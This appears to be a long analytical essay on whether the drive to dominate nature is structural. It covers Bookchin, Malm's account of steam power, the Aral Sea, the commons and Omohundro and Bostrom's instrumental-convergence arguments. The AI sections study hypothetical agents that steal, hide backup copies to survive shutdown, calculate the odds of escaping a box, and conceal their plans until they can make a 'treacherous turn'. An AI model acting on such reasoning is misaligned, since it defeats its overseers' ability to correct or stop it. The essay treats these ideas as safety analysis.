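Bookchin began as a Marxist but came to think that Marxists focused too narrowly on class, and anarchists too narrowly on the state. He preferred the word "hierarchy", meaning any system of command and obedience, including the rule of the old over the young, men over women, and bureaucrats over the masses they claim to serve. The elite in a hierarchy need not own anything, so the old men of a village might still decide whom the young women marry after a revolution had abolished private property and the state.

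In Bookchin's account, early preliterate peoples lived in "organic societies" held together by kinship, age groups and a sexual division of labour. They saw the differences between people, and between people and other living things, as variety, not rank. The household mattered more than politics or war, so women's work was very important. As public affairs grew, the elders and then men in general claimed them, at first more for prestige than for material gain. Economic classes came later and the state later still, with many reversals.

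Bookchin's reversal of Horkheimer and Adorno is smaller than he thought, because they too had sometimes put rule over people before rule over nature. The Institute for Social Ecology, where Bookchin had colleagues, cites the scholar Joseph Schmucker, who observed that since the beginning of recorded history people have struggled with nature inside societies already marked by domination. That is probably true, but most people who kept written records lived under kings and officials, so we cannot infer from it what came earlier.

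Bookchin's organic societies left bones, tools and some paintings, but no statement of how they regarded nature, so he had to infer their outlook largely from peoples whom anthropologists met much later. His order of events may be correct, but testing it requires cases where we know who held power, what they did to nature and preferably why.

### Why British cotton mills changed from water to steam

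Britain's change from water power to coal is far better recorded. In 1850 the country produced more than 60 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and its cotton industry had led the change. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, the Swedish human ecologist Andreas Malm (2013) asked why the mill owners switched.

The usual answer came from historians such as E. A. Wrigley, who thought that an economy living off the land must eventually run short of energy. Wrigley calculated that replacing Britain's coal with firewood in 1850 would have taken woodland one and a half times the country's area. Malm objected that this explanation assumes every society wants more energy and Britain happened to get it first. He was in effect accusing the historians of assuming the structural claim.

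Malm also thought the facts contradicted them. James Watt patented an engine that could turn machinery in 1784, but in 1800 British cotton mills had only 84 engines from Watt's firm and about a thousand water wheels. Steam overtook water only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. Malm relied on a 1983 study by Robert Gordon, who compared the power available in eleven rivers with what textile mills took from them in 1838. The mills used 3.4 per cent of the available power on the Irwell, which runs through Manchester, and 7.2 per cent on the Spodden, the most heavily used of the eleven. Water was also cheaper. The historian Stanley Chapman estimated that one horsepower in a cotton mill in 1840 cost £86 from steam and £59 from water.

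Malm argues that mill owners adopted steam because it gave them more power over their workers. The best waterfalls were often in thinly populated valleys, where an owner had to build a village and persuade people to move there. If he dismissed strikers, he had to bring in replacements from elsewhere. In Manchester, one firm boasted that it hired new hands if the old ones had not appeared by eight or nine on Monday morning. Steam's advantage grew after 1824, when Parliament legalised trade unions and strikes spread. The Ashworth brothers, whose mills ran on water, sacked the leaders of a strike in 1830 and had great trouble replacing them.

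Limits on working hours also made steam more attractive than water. When a river ran low, mill owners sent their workers home and later made them work extra hours on top of the normal twelve-hour day. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and young people and allowed water mills only an extra half-hour a day to make up lost time. Steam engines ran in any weather, and when Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, owners could speed them up to get nearly the same output from a shorter day.

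Malm gives the example of Robert Thom, an engineer who built reservoirs and aqueducts at Greenock in Scotland that could supply more power than all the steam engines in and around Glasgow. In 1834 about thirty of his waterfalls still had no tenant, although steam power in Glasgow cost nearly seven times as much as his water power. Thom attributed the vacancies to the draw of Glasgow's trade and its "trained population".

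Economic historians and geographers have answered Malm in several ways. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"*, recalculated the supply of water power from detailed terrain maps, climate records and a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites. They agree with Malm that the country as a whole had water power to spare, since no county used more than 14 per cent of its supply and most used less than 2 per cent. Around Manchester, their estimate for the Irwell is much higher, at about 40 per cent, partly because they allowed for a drier climate and left out high ground where hardly anyone had built a mill. On some tributaries the estimate reaches 153 per cent, so the mills could not all have run at full power at once. Many owners there first bought engines to pump water back up to their wheels.

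This is a serious correction, because Malm had treated water scarcity as refuted in the district where steam mattered most. But water was scarce only for owners who wanted to stay near Manchester. Jonell and colleagues say that moving would have been impractical because the owners would have left behind labour, skilled craftsmen and markets. Their account therefore explains why a Manchester mill needed another source of power, but Malm's is still needed to explain part of why the mills were in Manchester.

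Other critics dispute that part. Crafts and Wolf (2013), in *The Location of the UK Cotton Textiles Industry in 1838*, tested why the industry gathered in Lancashire. They report in VoxEU's *Agglomeration explains Lancashire's high wage success* that Lancashire's main advantages by 1838 were cheap coal and good access to markets. Water power had first drawn mills to the county, and owners who had already paid for buildings and machines stayed and added steam engines. *Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, a direct reply to Malm's later book on the subject, argues that steam engines in towns earned more despite their expense, because transport cost less and skilled workers and services were close by.

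These motives are hard to separate, because a town full of experienced spinners lets an owner quickly find a good worker or replace a troublesome one. Malm's best evidence is the Factory Acts and the strikes, which show that owners worried about control as well as supply. Bottomley, an economic historian at Cardiff University, emphasises instead that steam gave people access to practically limitless mechanical energy, and thinks it sustained Britain's industrial growth. He may well be right about the long run, but Malm rightly objects to explaining the owners' choice in the 1830s by what happened afterwards, since they were not choosing steam for the sake of long-run growth.

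The case weakens the structural claim in the form Malm encountered, which assumes a constant demand for energy that needs no further explanation. It also comes close to meeting one of the tests for the contingent claim, since the main shift to coal followed Parliament's changes to the law on unions and working hours. But steam had been spreading since the 1790s, and conflict over labour probably hastened the shift more than it caused it. No one involved proposed to control nature less, either. Thom's aqueducts were a large engineering project, and if Britain had chosen them, it would have extended its control over rivers instead of coalfields. We can therefore learn from Malm's evidence about the form that control took, but much less about whether it would have kept growing.

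### The Soviet Union and the Aral Sea

Malm blamed capital, so the obvious comparison is with the Soviet Union, which had abolished private capital. In 1948 its government announced the Great Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature, which called for planting more than five million hectares of trees in belts across the dry southern steppe and building tens of thousands of ponds and reservoirs. The historian Stephen Brain has argued that the plan was partly meant to reverse a drying of the climate that its supporters attributed to earlier deforestation. The government dropped most of the plan after Stalin died in 1953.

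In 1960 the Aral Sea in Central Asia was the fourth-largest lake in the world, with an area of about 68,000 square kilometres. Soviet planners sent more and more of the water from the two rivers that feed it, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, to cotton fields in the desert. The American geographer Philip Micklin reported in 1988 that the sea had fallen by nearly 13 metres since 1960 and lost 40 per cent of its area. By 2007 he put the fall at 23 metres and the losses at 74 per cent of the area and 90 per cent of the volume. The remaining water in the southern part had become about ten times as salty, and most of the native fish had died. Winds carried salt and dust from the dry seabed over the people who lived nearby.

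Many planners expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton would be worth more than the fish, so this was not simply a miscalculation. Before the revolution, the Russian geographer Aleksandr Voeikov had already argued that it was wasteful to let the rivers evaporate in a desert lake when they could water crops.

The drying of the Aral Sea is strong evidence against any version of the contingent claim that blames private owners alone. No shareholder profited from the canals, and the state that dug them claimed to act for the workers. The case is consistent with Bookchin's version, because Soviet ministries gave orders that a fisherman on the Aral coast could not challenge. It is also technically consistent with Horkheimer's 1935 position, since he wanted common control by the people affected and they never had it. But defending the theory this way makes it harder to test, because critics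 can no longer point to any large state as a counterexample.

The Aral Sea case is weaker support for the structural claim than it might seem. Soviet managers had output targets to meet, and the country had military rivals, so the canals do not show what people do merely because they have goals. The state also sometimes abandoned such projects. In 1986 it cancelled a plan to divert part of the flow of Siberian rivers south, which would have been expensive and had drawn public protests from scientists and writers. Much of the damage to the sea came after 1991, when the newly independent republics kept the canals and the cotton. Millions of people still depended on irrigated land. But in 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam that saved the small northern part of the sea, and fish and fishermen have returned there.

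### Large animals and the first human arrivals

All these societies had rulers. Evidence on whether people without classes or states ever did large-scale damage comes from much earlier. According to a 2024 review by the Danish ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues, 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more were alive about 50,000 years ago, and 11 are left. They count at least 161 mammal species that died out in this period, most of them large, and conclude that humans were the main cause.

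The argument that hunters drove many large animals extinct rests first on timing. Large animals disappeared from Australia more than 40,000 years ago, from most of the Americas roughly 13,000 to 11,000 years ago, and from New Zealand about six centuries ago, in each case after people arrived. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland but survived for several thousand years more on Caribbean islands that people had not yet reached. Many of the lost species had also lived through earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Small animals mostly survived, which hunting explains better than climate does, because large animals breed slowly and take longer to replace their losses.

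Hunting can wipe out a slow-breeding species without any mass slaughter. Suppose a herd of 1,000 animals grows by 3 per cent a year when nobody hunts it. If people kill 40 a year, the herd shrinks by only ten in the first year, which they would hardly notice. If they continue at that rate, the herd is gone in about 47 years.

Climate remains a serious rival explanation in some regions. In 2021 the archaeologist Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to track the numbers of people and large animals in North America. They found that the animals declined with a sharp cooling about 12,900 years ago, with no consistent link to human population growth. Human footprints in New Mexico, which their discoverers date to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago, also suggest that people and mammoths shared the continent for some ten thousand years before the mammoths disappeared. Svenning and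 his colleagues have the better argument for the world as a whole, since climate does not explain why the losses followed people from one land to the next. In North America both causes may have mattered, because hunting is more dangerous to a herd already short of food.

The clearest case is New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers killed off the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, in less than 150 years. A 2014 study led by Richard Holdaway estimated that the settlers numbered no more than about 2,000 before the birds disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. But Polynesian societies had chiefs, so this case is not evidence about people without hierarchy. The older extinctions in Australia are more relevant, because as far as anyone knows the people there were foragers without classes or states, but the evidence about what killed the animals is much weaker.

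These losses weaken the belief that large-scale damage to nature began with class society. They are a particular problem for Bookchin, who held that organic societies had an ecological outlook that influenced how they treated other living things. Either some early foragers lacked this outlook, or it did not protect the animals. The losses are harder to use against his central thesis, which concerns the idea of domination, because a hunter can help to exterminate a species without any idea of mastering nature. He may not even know that the animals are becoming scarce outside his own valley. The extinctions also cannot support Horkheimer's remark about the first man, because they do not show what these hunters wanted beyond food.

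### Foragers with few wants

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins first presented the argument of *The Original Affluent Society* in 1966. He argued that people can be affluent by producing much or by desiring little, and that hunters and gatherers had taken the second way. His best evidence came from Richard Lee, who kept a diary for four weeks in 1964 at Dobe, a camp of !Kung people in the Kalahari. Adults there spent about two and a half days a week getting food, at roughly six hours a day. They could have worked longer and stored a surplus, but they rested, visited and danced instead.

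Critics have shown that this picture was too cheerful. Lee later added the time people spent making tools, cooking and doing housework, and arrived at a little over forty hours a week. David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), pointed to hunger and the deaths of small children. Few people with a choice would call a life affluent if they expected several of their children to die. Kaplan also noted that the other main study Sahlins used, from northern Australia, covered small groups for no more than two weeks.

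But the criticism is mostly about comfort. It does not refute the observation that the !Kung had free time and did not use it to gather more, which counts against the claim that anyone with goals will try to acquire without limit. Eating enough is a goal that can be met, and the !Kung stopped gathering when they had met it.

Sahlins, however, gave a reason for the foragers' restraint that has little to do with modest desires. A group that moves camp every few weeks must carry whatever it owns, so a second cooking pot is a burden. If that was the reason, people should start to accumulate when they stop moving, and at Dobe they did. The archaeologist John Yellen reported in 1990 that the !Kung there had begun to keep livestock and store possessions, and that they built their huts farther apart and shared less. This fits the conditional claim well, but it is not a clean test because settlement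 came together with wages, shops and new neighbours, any of which could have given people new wants. The foragers' restraint was real, but it may have depended on circumstances they had not chosen.

### Commons that lasted

A better test comes from settled farmers who could have taken more. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for periods ranging from a hundred to more than a thousand years. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade citizens to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Families got most of their winter hay from their own meadows, so nobody could buy a large herd in spring, fatten it on the common pasture and sell it in autumn. The official who fined offenders kept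 half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

Ostrom identified principles that the successful cases shared. The users had settled who could take from the resource and had fitted the limits on use to local conditions. Most people bound by the rules could help change them. The users watched one another or paid guards they could dismiss, and they punished first offences lightly and later ones more severely. They had a cheap way to settle disputes, such as the water court that still meets in Valencia on Thursdays, and the government left them free to organise. Large systems were organised this way at several levels. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found moderately strong support for these principles.

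The villagers of Törbel wanted milk, cheese and income as much as other farmers did. They had the means to put more cows on the mountain, but for centuries they held back because they had agreed on rules and enforced them. Their case is the strongest evidence in this section against the structural claim as it applies to human beings. It also supports the contingent claim, because the difference lay in an institution that people had made.

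Ostrom's evidence is less helpful to Bookchin. Some of the commons she studied were in Japanese villages that restricted the cutting of wood and fodder under feudal lords, in a very hierarchical society. Hierarchy evidently does not stop people from limiting what they take, even if Bookchin was right that it gave them the idea of dominating nature.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such arrangements fail, and she described several that did. They were also fairly small, with at most about 15,000 users. Törbel's rules were fair among the villagers but excluded outsiders. Under a document of 1483, any stranger who bought land there was denied use of the commons. This fits Leiss's observation that control of everyday nature usually means keeping somebody else away from it. The villagers also still controlled nature, since they limited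 their herds so that the pasture would go on feeding cows. The rule of 1517 would not have stopped a family from clearing more of its own land to grow winter hay.

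## Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources, 2007–2014

The villagers of Törbel kept their herds small because they had agreed on a limit and could fine anyone who broke it. Omohundro thought that an agent whose goal included no such limit, and which nobody could fine, would keep gathering resources even if its designers had given it a harmless task. He does not refer to landlords, classes or markets, so if his argument is sound, it supports the structural claim better than anything in Horkheimer and Adorno.

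### From having a goal to seeking resources

Omohundro first published the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in November 2007 and revised it for a conference the following year. The restatement that Omohundro published in 2013 is shorter, and one can number its steps:

1. Most goals take matter, energy or computing power to achieve.
2. An agent with more of these can usually achieve a better outcome.
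3. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
4. A rational system will therefore try to get more resources, unless something counteracts this.

Pursuing a goal takes resources. Even an agent that only wants to think about prime numbers needs something to think with and energy to run it.

The claim that more resources usually help is also plausible, because an agent can leave a surplus unused. But this reasoning assumes that storing and guarding the surplus uses up no resources and that the surplus alarms no one. A country that doubles its stock of missiles may end up less safe if its neighbours respond by doubling theirs.

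Omohundro supported the claim about rationality with a theorem from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) explains that an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would travel in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off. Business competition and natural selection create pressure to correct such mistakes only where a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite its own software would look for every mistake that anyone might exploit, and remove it in advance if doing so did not take too many resources.

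Bostrom was less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. The theorem also leaves open what the agent prefers. A hermit who prefers to own as little as possible is consistent, and nobody can exploit him by offering him more. Any reason to acquire things therefore has to come from the claims that achieving goals takes resources and that more resources help.

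Omohundro called this tendency a drive. Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner urge, and the distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the agent's behaviour. Hunger persists even when a person knows that a meal is coming, but a machine that collects steel only to make paperclips has no reason to collect more once steel stops helping. Its designers therefore cannot remove the interest in steel alone and have to change the goal or the circumstances that make steel useful.

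### How the chess robot comes to steal

The chess robot's goal of winning as many games as possible requires more resources than the goal of playing well. The one-sentence versions that Self-Aware Systems published in 2016 include the argument that the robot should try to make copies of itself if they would play more chess. Extra computing power eventually makes little difference to a single game, but a robot trying to win as many games as possible can always use another copy, and each copy needs a computer.

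Computers cost money, which the robot could earn by giving lessons or steal from a bank. It compares these plans only by the number of wins it can expect from each, so the bank's loss does not count against stealing.

The robot is indifferent to its victim, but whether it steals also depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games, and the stolen money would buy enough computing power to raise this to 10,500. If the police catch it, its owner unplugs it and it wins no more games. With a 1 per cent chance of capture, the robbery gives it 0.99 × 10,500 = 10,395 expected wins, so it robs the bank. With a 10 per cent chance, the robbery gives it only 9,450, so it does better to give lessons.

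The robot could also make capture less serious. Omohundro expected such systems to protect themselves by making copies and storing their data in several places. Suppose the robot first hides a copy that would win 9,000 games if the owner unplugged the original. The robbery with a 10 per cent risk of capture then gives it 0.9 × 10,500 + 0.1 × 9,000 = 10,350 expected wins, so it goes ahead. With the same goal, whether the robot steals depends on how likely the police are to catch it and whether it has a backup.

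Theft is also quick, and Omohundro gave two reasons why systems would want resources early. The first is that they can use them for longer. A computer that adds 100 wins a year gives the robot 1,000 extra wins over ten years, but 500 over five. The second is what he called a first-mover advantage, because whoever takes something first can keep others from using it. This reason would not apply to a robot alone in the world. He expected the first-mover advantage to make systems search for unclaimed resources, eventually in space.

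Omohundro did not explain when a system would trade for what others hold and when it would use manipulation, theft, domination or murder, but the robot would presumably choose whichever used the fewest resources. It would trade when the owner could defend his property or make something the robot could not. It would dominate an owner who was more useful alive and obedient, as a chess tutor might be, and murder one who was merely an obstacle. Systems could also get more resources without taking them from anyone, and Omohundro expected them to develop new ways of using solar and fusion energy.

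### Bostrom's more cautious version

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because these would make them more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. He discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He does not claim that this makes an agent's actions predictable, since a very intelligent agent might pursue any of these in ways that no human has thought of.

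People accumulate much of their wealth to impress or influence one another. Bostrom argued that even a machine with no social life could have reason to acquire more than the hardware it needed to run on, partly because the value of resources depends on technology. A medieval farmer could do nothing with a tonne of uranium, but an agent with mature technology could turn almost any matter and energy into faster computers, backups or defences. Bostrom also expected resources to become easier to acquire. In space, an agent might need to launch only a single self-copying probe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if each new gain was worth little.

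Bostrom applied this argument even to an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. A machine whose only aim was to keep one garden in perfect order would need very little for the garden itself, but it could use material from elsewhere to build computers that plan the planting better, and then to build stronger walls. If the material kept getting easier to obtain, the machine might never stop acquiring it.

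Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources either. Suppose an agent counts anything ten years away as worth half as much as the same thing today. The returns from an expedition sent in a hundred years count for about a thousandth as much as those from one sent now, but so do the resources it uses. If the expedition is worth sending today, it will be worth sending then. Impatience would stop the agent only if even the first expedition's returns were not worth the wait.

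Bostrom's strongest claim is that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead what he calls a singleton to acquire resources without limit. A singleton is an agent with no significant rivals or opposition, which can decide alone what happens in the world. The claim does not cover agents that lack easy access to resources or have rivals of similar power. A latecomer, for example, might find that others had already taken everything. Bostrom also admitted that nobody yet fully understood how several superintelligent agents would affect one another's reasons for acting.

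Bostrom listed reasons why even a singleton might not develop a technology, such as the expense, a binding promise, a final value that forbids it, or doubt about the singleton's own stability. Some of these could also be reasons not to acquire resources. For example, a world government that feared a civil war might not want armed outposts that rebels could seize.

Bostrom thus turned Omohundro's nearly structural claim into a conditional one, although he expected a superintelligence with no rivals to meet the conditions.

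Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes several ways an AI could go disastrously wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains one of them, "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. In one of his examples, designers ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computers to work on it. Although the question has only one answer, the AI can always use another computer to look for it or check it.

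### When a satiable goal stops being satiable

In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips may have reason to keep checking that it has made 32. A small calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows when it would stop checking.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose the machine is already 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. With each further unit of resources it can inspect the paperclips again and replace any bad ones, which halves the remaining chance of failure. After R units, its chance of success is

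p(R) = 1 − 0.01 × 2^(−R)

Suppose also that each unit costs the machine 0.0001 in utility.

| Units acquired | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit | Worth the cost of 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – | – |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | yes |
| 3 | 99.875% | 0.00125 | yes |
| 4 | 99.938% | 0.000625 | yes |
| 5 | 99.969% | 0.000313 | yes |
| 6 | 99.984% | 0.000156 | yes |
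| 7 | 99.992% | 0.000078 | no |

The machine stops after six units, when its chance of failure is about 1 in 6,400. If acquiring units had no downside, it would never stop, because each one halves the remaining chance of failure. All the gains after the sixth unit add up to less than 0.0002, but an agent that maximises expected utility takes any gain that has no downside, however small.

If the price of resources is lower but still constant, the machine acquires only a few more units. At a tenth of the original price, it stops after nine units instead of six. It continues without end only if the price keeps falling as fast as the benefit does, for example if the first unit costs 0.004 and each later one costs half as much as the one before. Bostrom's argument about the garden or the home planet therefore works only if the price keeps falling towards zero.

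Machines with the same minimal goal may acquire different numbers of units, depending as much on their initial chance of success as on the cost of each unit. At the original cost, a machine that began with a 50 per cent chance of success would acquire twelve units. One that began with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would acquire none, because the first unit would raise its chance of success by only 0.00005.

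Bostrom allowed for exceptions. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post of notes on his chapter, quotes him as saying that the AI will have no reason to stop unless its motivation system "is of a special kind" or its goal penalises very wide effects on the world. A machine that settled for a 99.9 per cent chance of success would be of this special kind. It could stop after four units even if acquiring more had no drawback, because it does not maximise expected utility and so Omohundro's third step does not apply to it. But it might still choose an extravagant plan if that were the first it found that met its target. A penalty for wide effects works by subtracting utility for each unit acquired.

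This calculation counts only the machine's own losses, so taking a resource can be worthwhile for the machine even when it does great harm to others. If it melts down a family's car for steel, the family's loss doesn't count unless the machine's goal includes it or someone can penalize the machine. Owners who can refuse to sell and courts that can punish theft make resources harder or riskier to acquire, so how much the machine acquires depends partly on how much power other people have.

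### When an agent would trade and when it would attack

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. A lower chance of winning makes an attack less likely to succeed, and it also gives the AI less reason to attack. What matters most is how the AI values cooperation compared with winning and losing. One can write this as a condition. The AI prefers to attack if

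p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

where p is its chance of winning, W the value it puts on victory, L the value of defeat and C the value of cooperation.

If victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, the AI attacks when p, its chance of winning, is greater than C, the value it places on cooperating. Consider a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and that people have offered 1 per cent of the world's steel. If it values steel in proportion to the amount, C is 0.01, so a 2 per cent chance of winning is enough for it to attack. A machine that wants 32 paperclips, and can buy the six units it needs to check them, has a C of about 0.999, so it would attack only if it were more than about 99.9 per cent sure of winning. Shulman therefore suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. He also suggested that people make credible commitments to narrow the gap between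 what the AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

Designers might achieve something similar by making the AI averse to risk. Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on Shulman's work, began with an AI that is confined to a box and puts its chance of escaping at 80 per cent. Suppose that escape would bring it a thousand planets and that people offer it one planet to stay. If it values a thousand planets a thousand times as much as one, it will try to escape. If the first planet gives it 90 per cent of the value of all thousand, it will stay, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. The AI would stay even if it did not care about people at all, but it would try to escape once it put its chance of success above 90 per cent.

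An AI can also cooperate now and attack later. Bostrom (2012) gave the example of a machine that calculates the decimals of pi. It behaves well while cooperation gets it more decimals, but if it came to expect more from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom (2014) added that a weak AI whose makers would reject its plan might hide the plan until nobody could stop it, and called this a "treacherous turn". This fits Shulman's condition that cooperation depends on the odds, but makes the condition much less reassuring, because an AI's good behaviour when it has a 30 per cent chance of winning is poor evidence of how it will behave when it has a 95 per cent chance.

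Promises could help if each side had reason to believe the other's. Bostrom suggested that an agent might make keeping its word a final goal and let others verify this, since partners might otherwise not trust it enough to deal with it. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited Shulman with a more aggressive version, in which an agent adds a desire for retaliation to its utility function, even if retaliating would harm it, and reveals this to deter attackers. Both methods work only if the other side can inspect the agent's goals. People cannot rewrite and display their goals this way, so they could check a machine's promise more easily than a machine could check theirs.

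Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes peace between people and AIs harder. They use game-theoretic models to show that the two sides will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disempower or destroy the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than in conflict. Suppose that each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from mutual attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0. Attacking is then always better. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring claims in court, as companies can. If the resulting trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so trust would remain important.

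Property rights for AIs are also risky, because an AI with an insatiable goal could use them to acquire almost everything legally. It might buy up farmland for decades until most people had to rent from it and no government dared to tax it. The AI would then dominate the people living there. Acquisition becomes domination when others can no longer refuse or resist, which can happen through trade as well as force. In terms of Shulman's condition, this happens at the latest when the AI is so sure of winning that people can offer it nothing better than victory.

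### Omohundro's remedy

Omohundro compared the chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He cited estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, and observed that laws and their enforcement usually keep them from causing harm. He therefore recommended enforceable laws as well as cooperative goals.

The comparison with a sociopath supports using law to restrain weak systems. A sociopath who robs a bank is no stronger than anyone else, and the police outnumber him. Fines and prisons deter him, just as the risk of being unplugged restrained the chess robot. Omohundro also thought that a criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its utility function to avoid imprisonment. But a system that could defeat the police would not have to accept that bargain. Either other systems must enforce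 the law against it, as Omohundro proposed for the longer term, or its own goals must restrain it.

Omohundro recognised that such goals are hard to write. Designers could give the chess robot a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, but it would still want money and might rob people just outside that distance. If they taught it that taking things by force was wrong, it might hire someone else to do it. Each prohibition discourages one method, and the robot switches to the next best one. A goal that penalised every harm to people would cover all the methods, but its designers would first have to define harm.

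Shulman's suggestion of giving the robot demands that it can satisfy with few resources avoids much of this difficulty, because it makes extra money nearly worthless to the robot instead of forbidding each way of getting it. A robot whose goal was to win only a hundred games would have little reason to seek money once it had won them. It might still want to check that it had counted its wins correctly, and would need some reason not to take other people's computers to do so.

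## Estimates and models of expansion into space, and the objections, 1998–2026

A chess robot that can always use another computer would eventually want material from beyond the Earth. Omohundro and Bostrom expected this, but their papers setting out the argument did not calculate how much such an agent could reach or how much energy it would need. Other researchers have tried to, mostly for human or alien civilisations. If their calculations are right, distance and energy requirements would do little to stop an agent that wanted everything, but the calculations do not show whether any agent would want that.

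### Bostrom's estimate of what delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) quantified something like Bacon's third ambition, human dominion over the universe. He described the stars as "illuminating and heating empty rooms". A civilisation could use their energy to support people, so he counted every year that nobody does as a loss. This treats the reachable universe as a stock of resources that runs down whether or not anyone uses it.

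Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains 10^13 stars. He assumed that a computer built around one star could carry out 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The number of minds the supercluster could run at once is then

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second. Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that computers can have minds. With ten billion biological people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

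The lost lives are ones that never begin, so nobody dies because of the delay. The inputs are also very rough, and the figure for computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom replied that the exact numbers don't matter because even the lowest estimate is huge. But he rejected one estimate, a loss of 10^46 lives a century, as too generous because it assumed people could use all the energy now going to waste.

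The loss matters most to someone who thinks that more happy lives are always better, whenever people live them. By definition, no number of happy lives would be enough for such a person. Most people's wants are different, and Bostrom noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Bostrom thought future technology might change this by letting people spend resources on longer lives and greater mental powers, but that is a guess about what people would come to want.

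Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduced the risk of human extinction or permanent failure by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of one per cent of that time. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, since those people will die if the technology comes too late.

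### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg asked what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. They worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts on Mercury, where machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power equipment that digs up rock and throws it into orbit, and other machines turn the rock into mirrors and generators. These collect more sunlight and beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors. Because the power grows exponentially, the machines take the whole planet apart in about 31 years, most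 of it in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed.

The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, so a probe needs fuel only to slow down when it arrives. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds collectors and more probes from the material there. Armstrong and Sandberg set the replicator's mass at 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns.

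Braking takes far more mass than the replicator itself. The mass of the probe at launch is

m = 30 grams × exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ e)

where v/c is its speed as a share of the speed of light and e measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. For a fission rocket e is about 0.04. At half the speed of light the exponential is then about a million, so stopping 30 grams takes a probe of more than 30 tonnes.

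| Braking rocket | Share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Faster probes could reach more galaxies, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for a slow probe to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, because dust collisions do more damage at that speed. In the fission case, launching about 231 million probes takes 1.13 × 10^29 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second. If a third of that reaches the launchers and they waste half of it, the swarm collects enough in half an hour. The six hours in the paper's title refers to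 the fusion case. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in one cautious 1980 design, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years.

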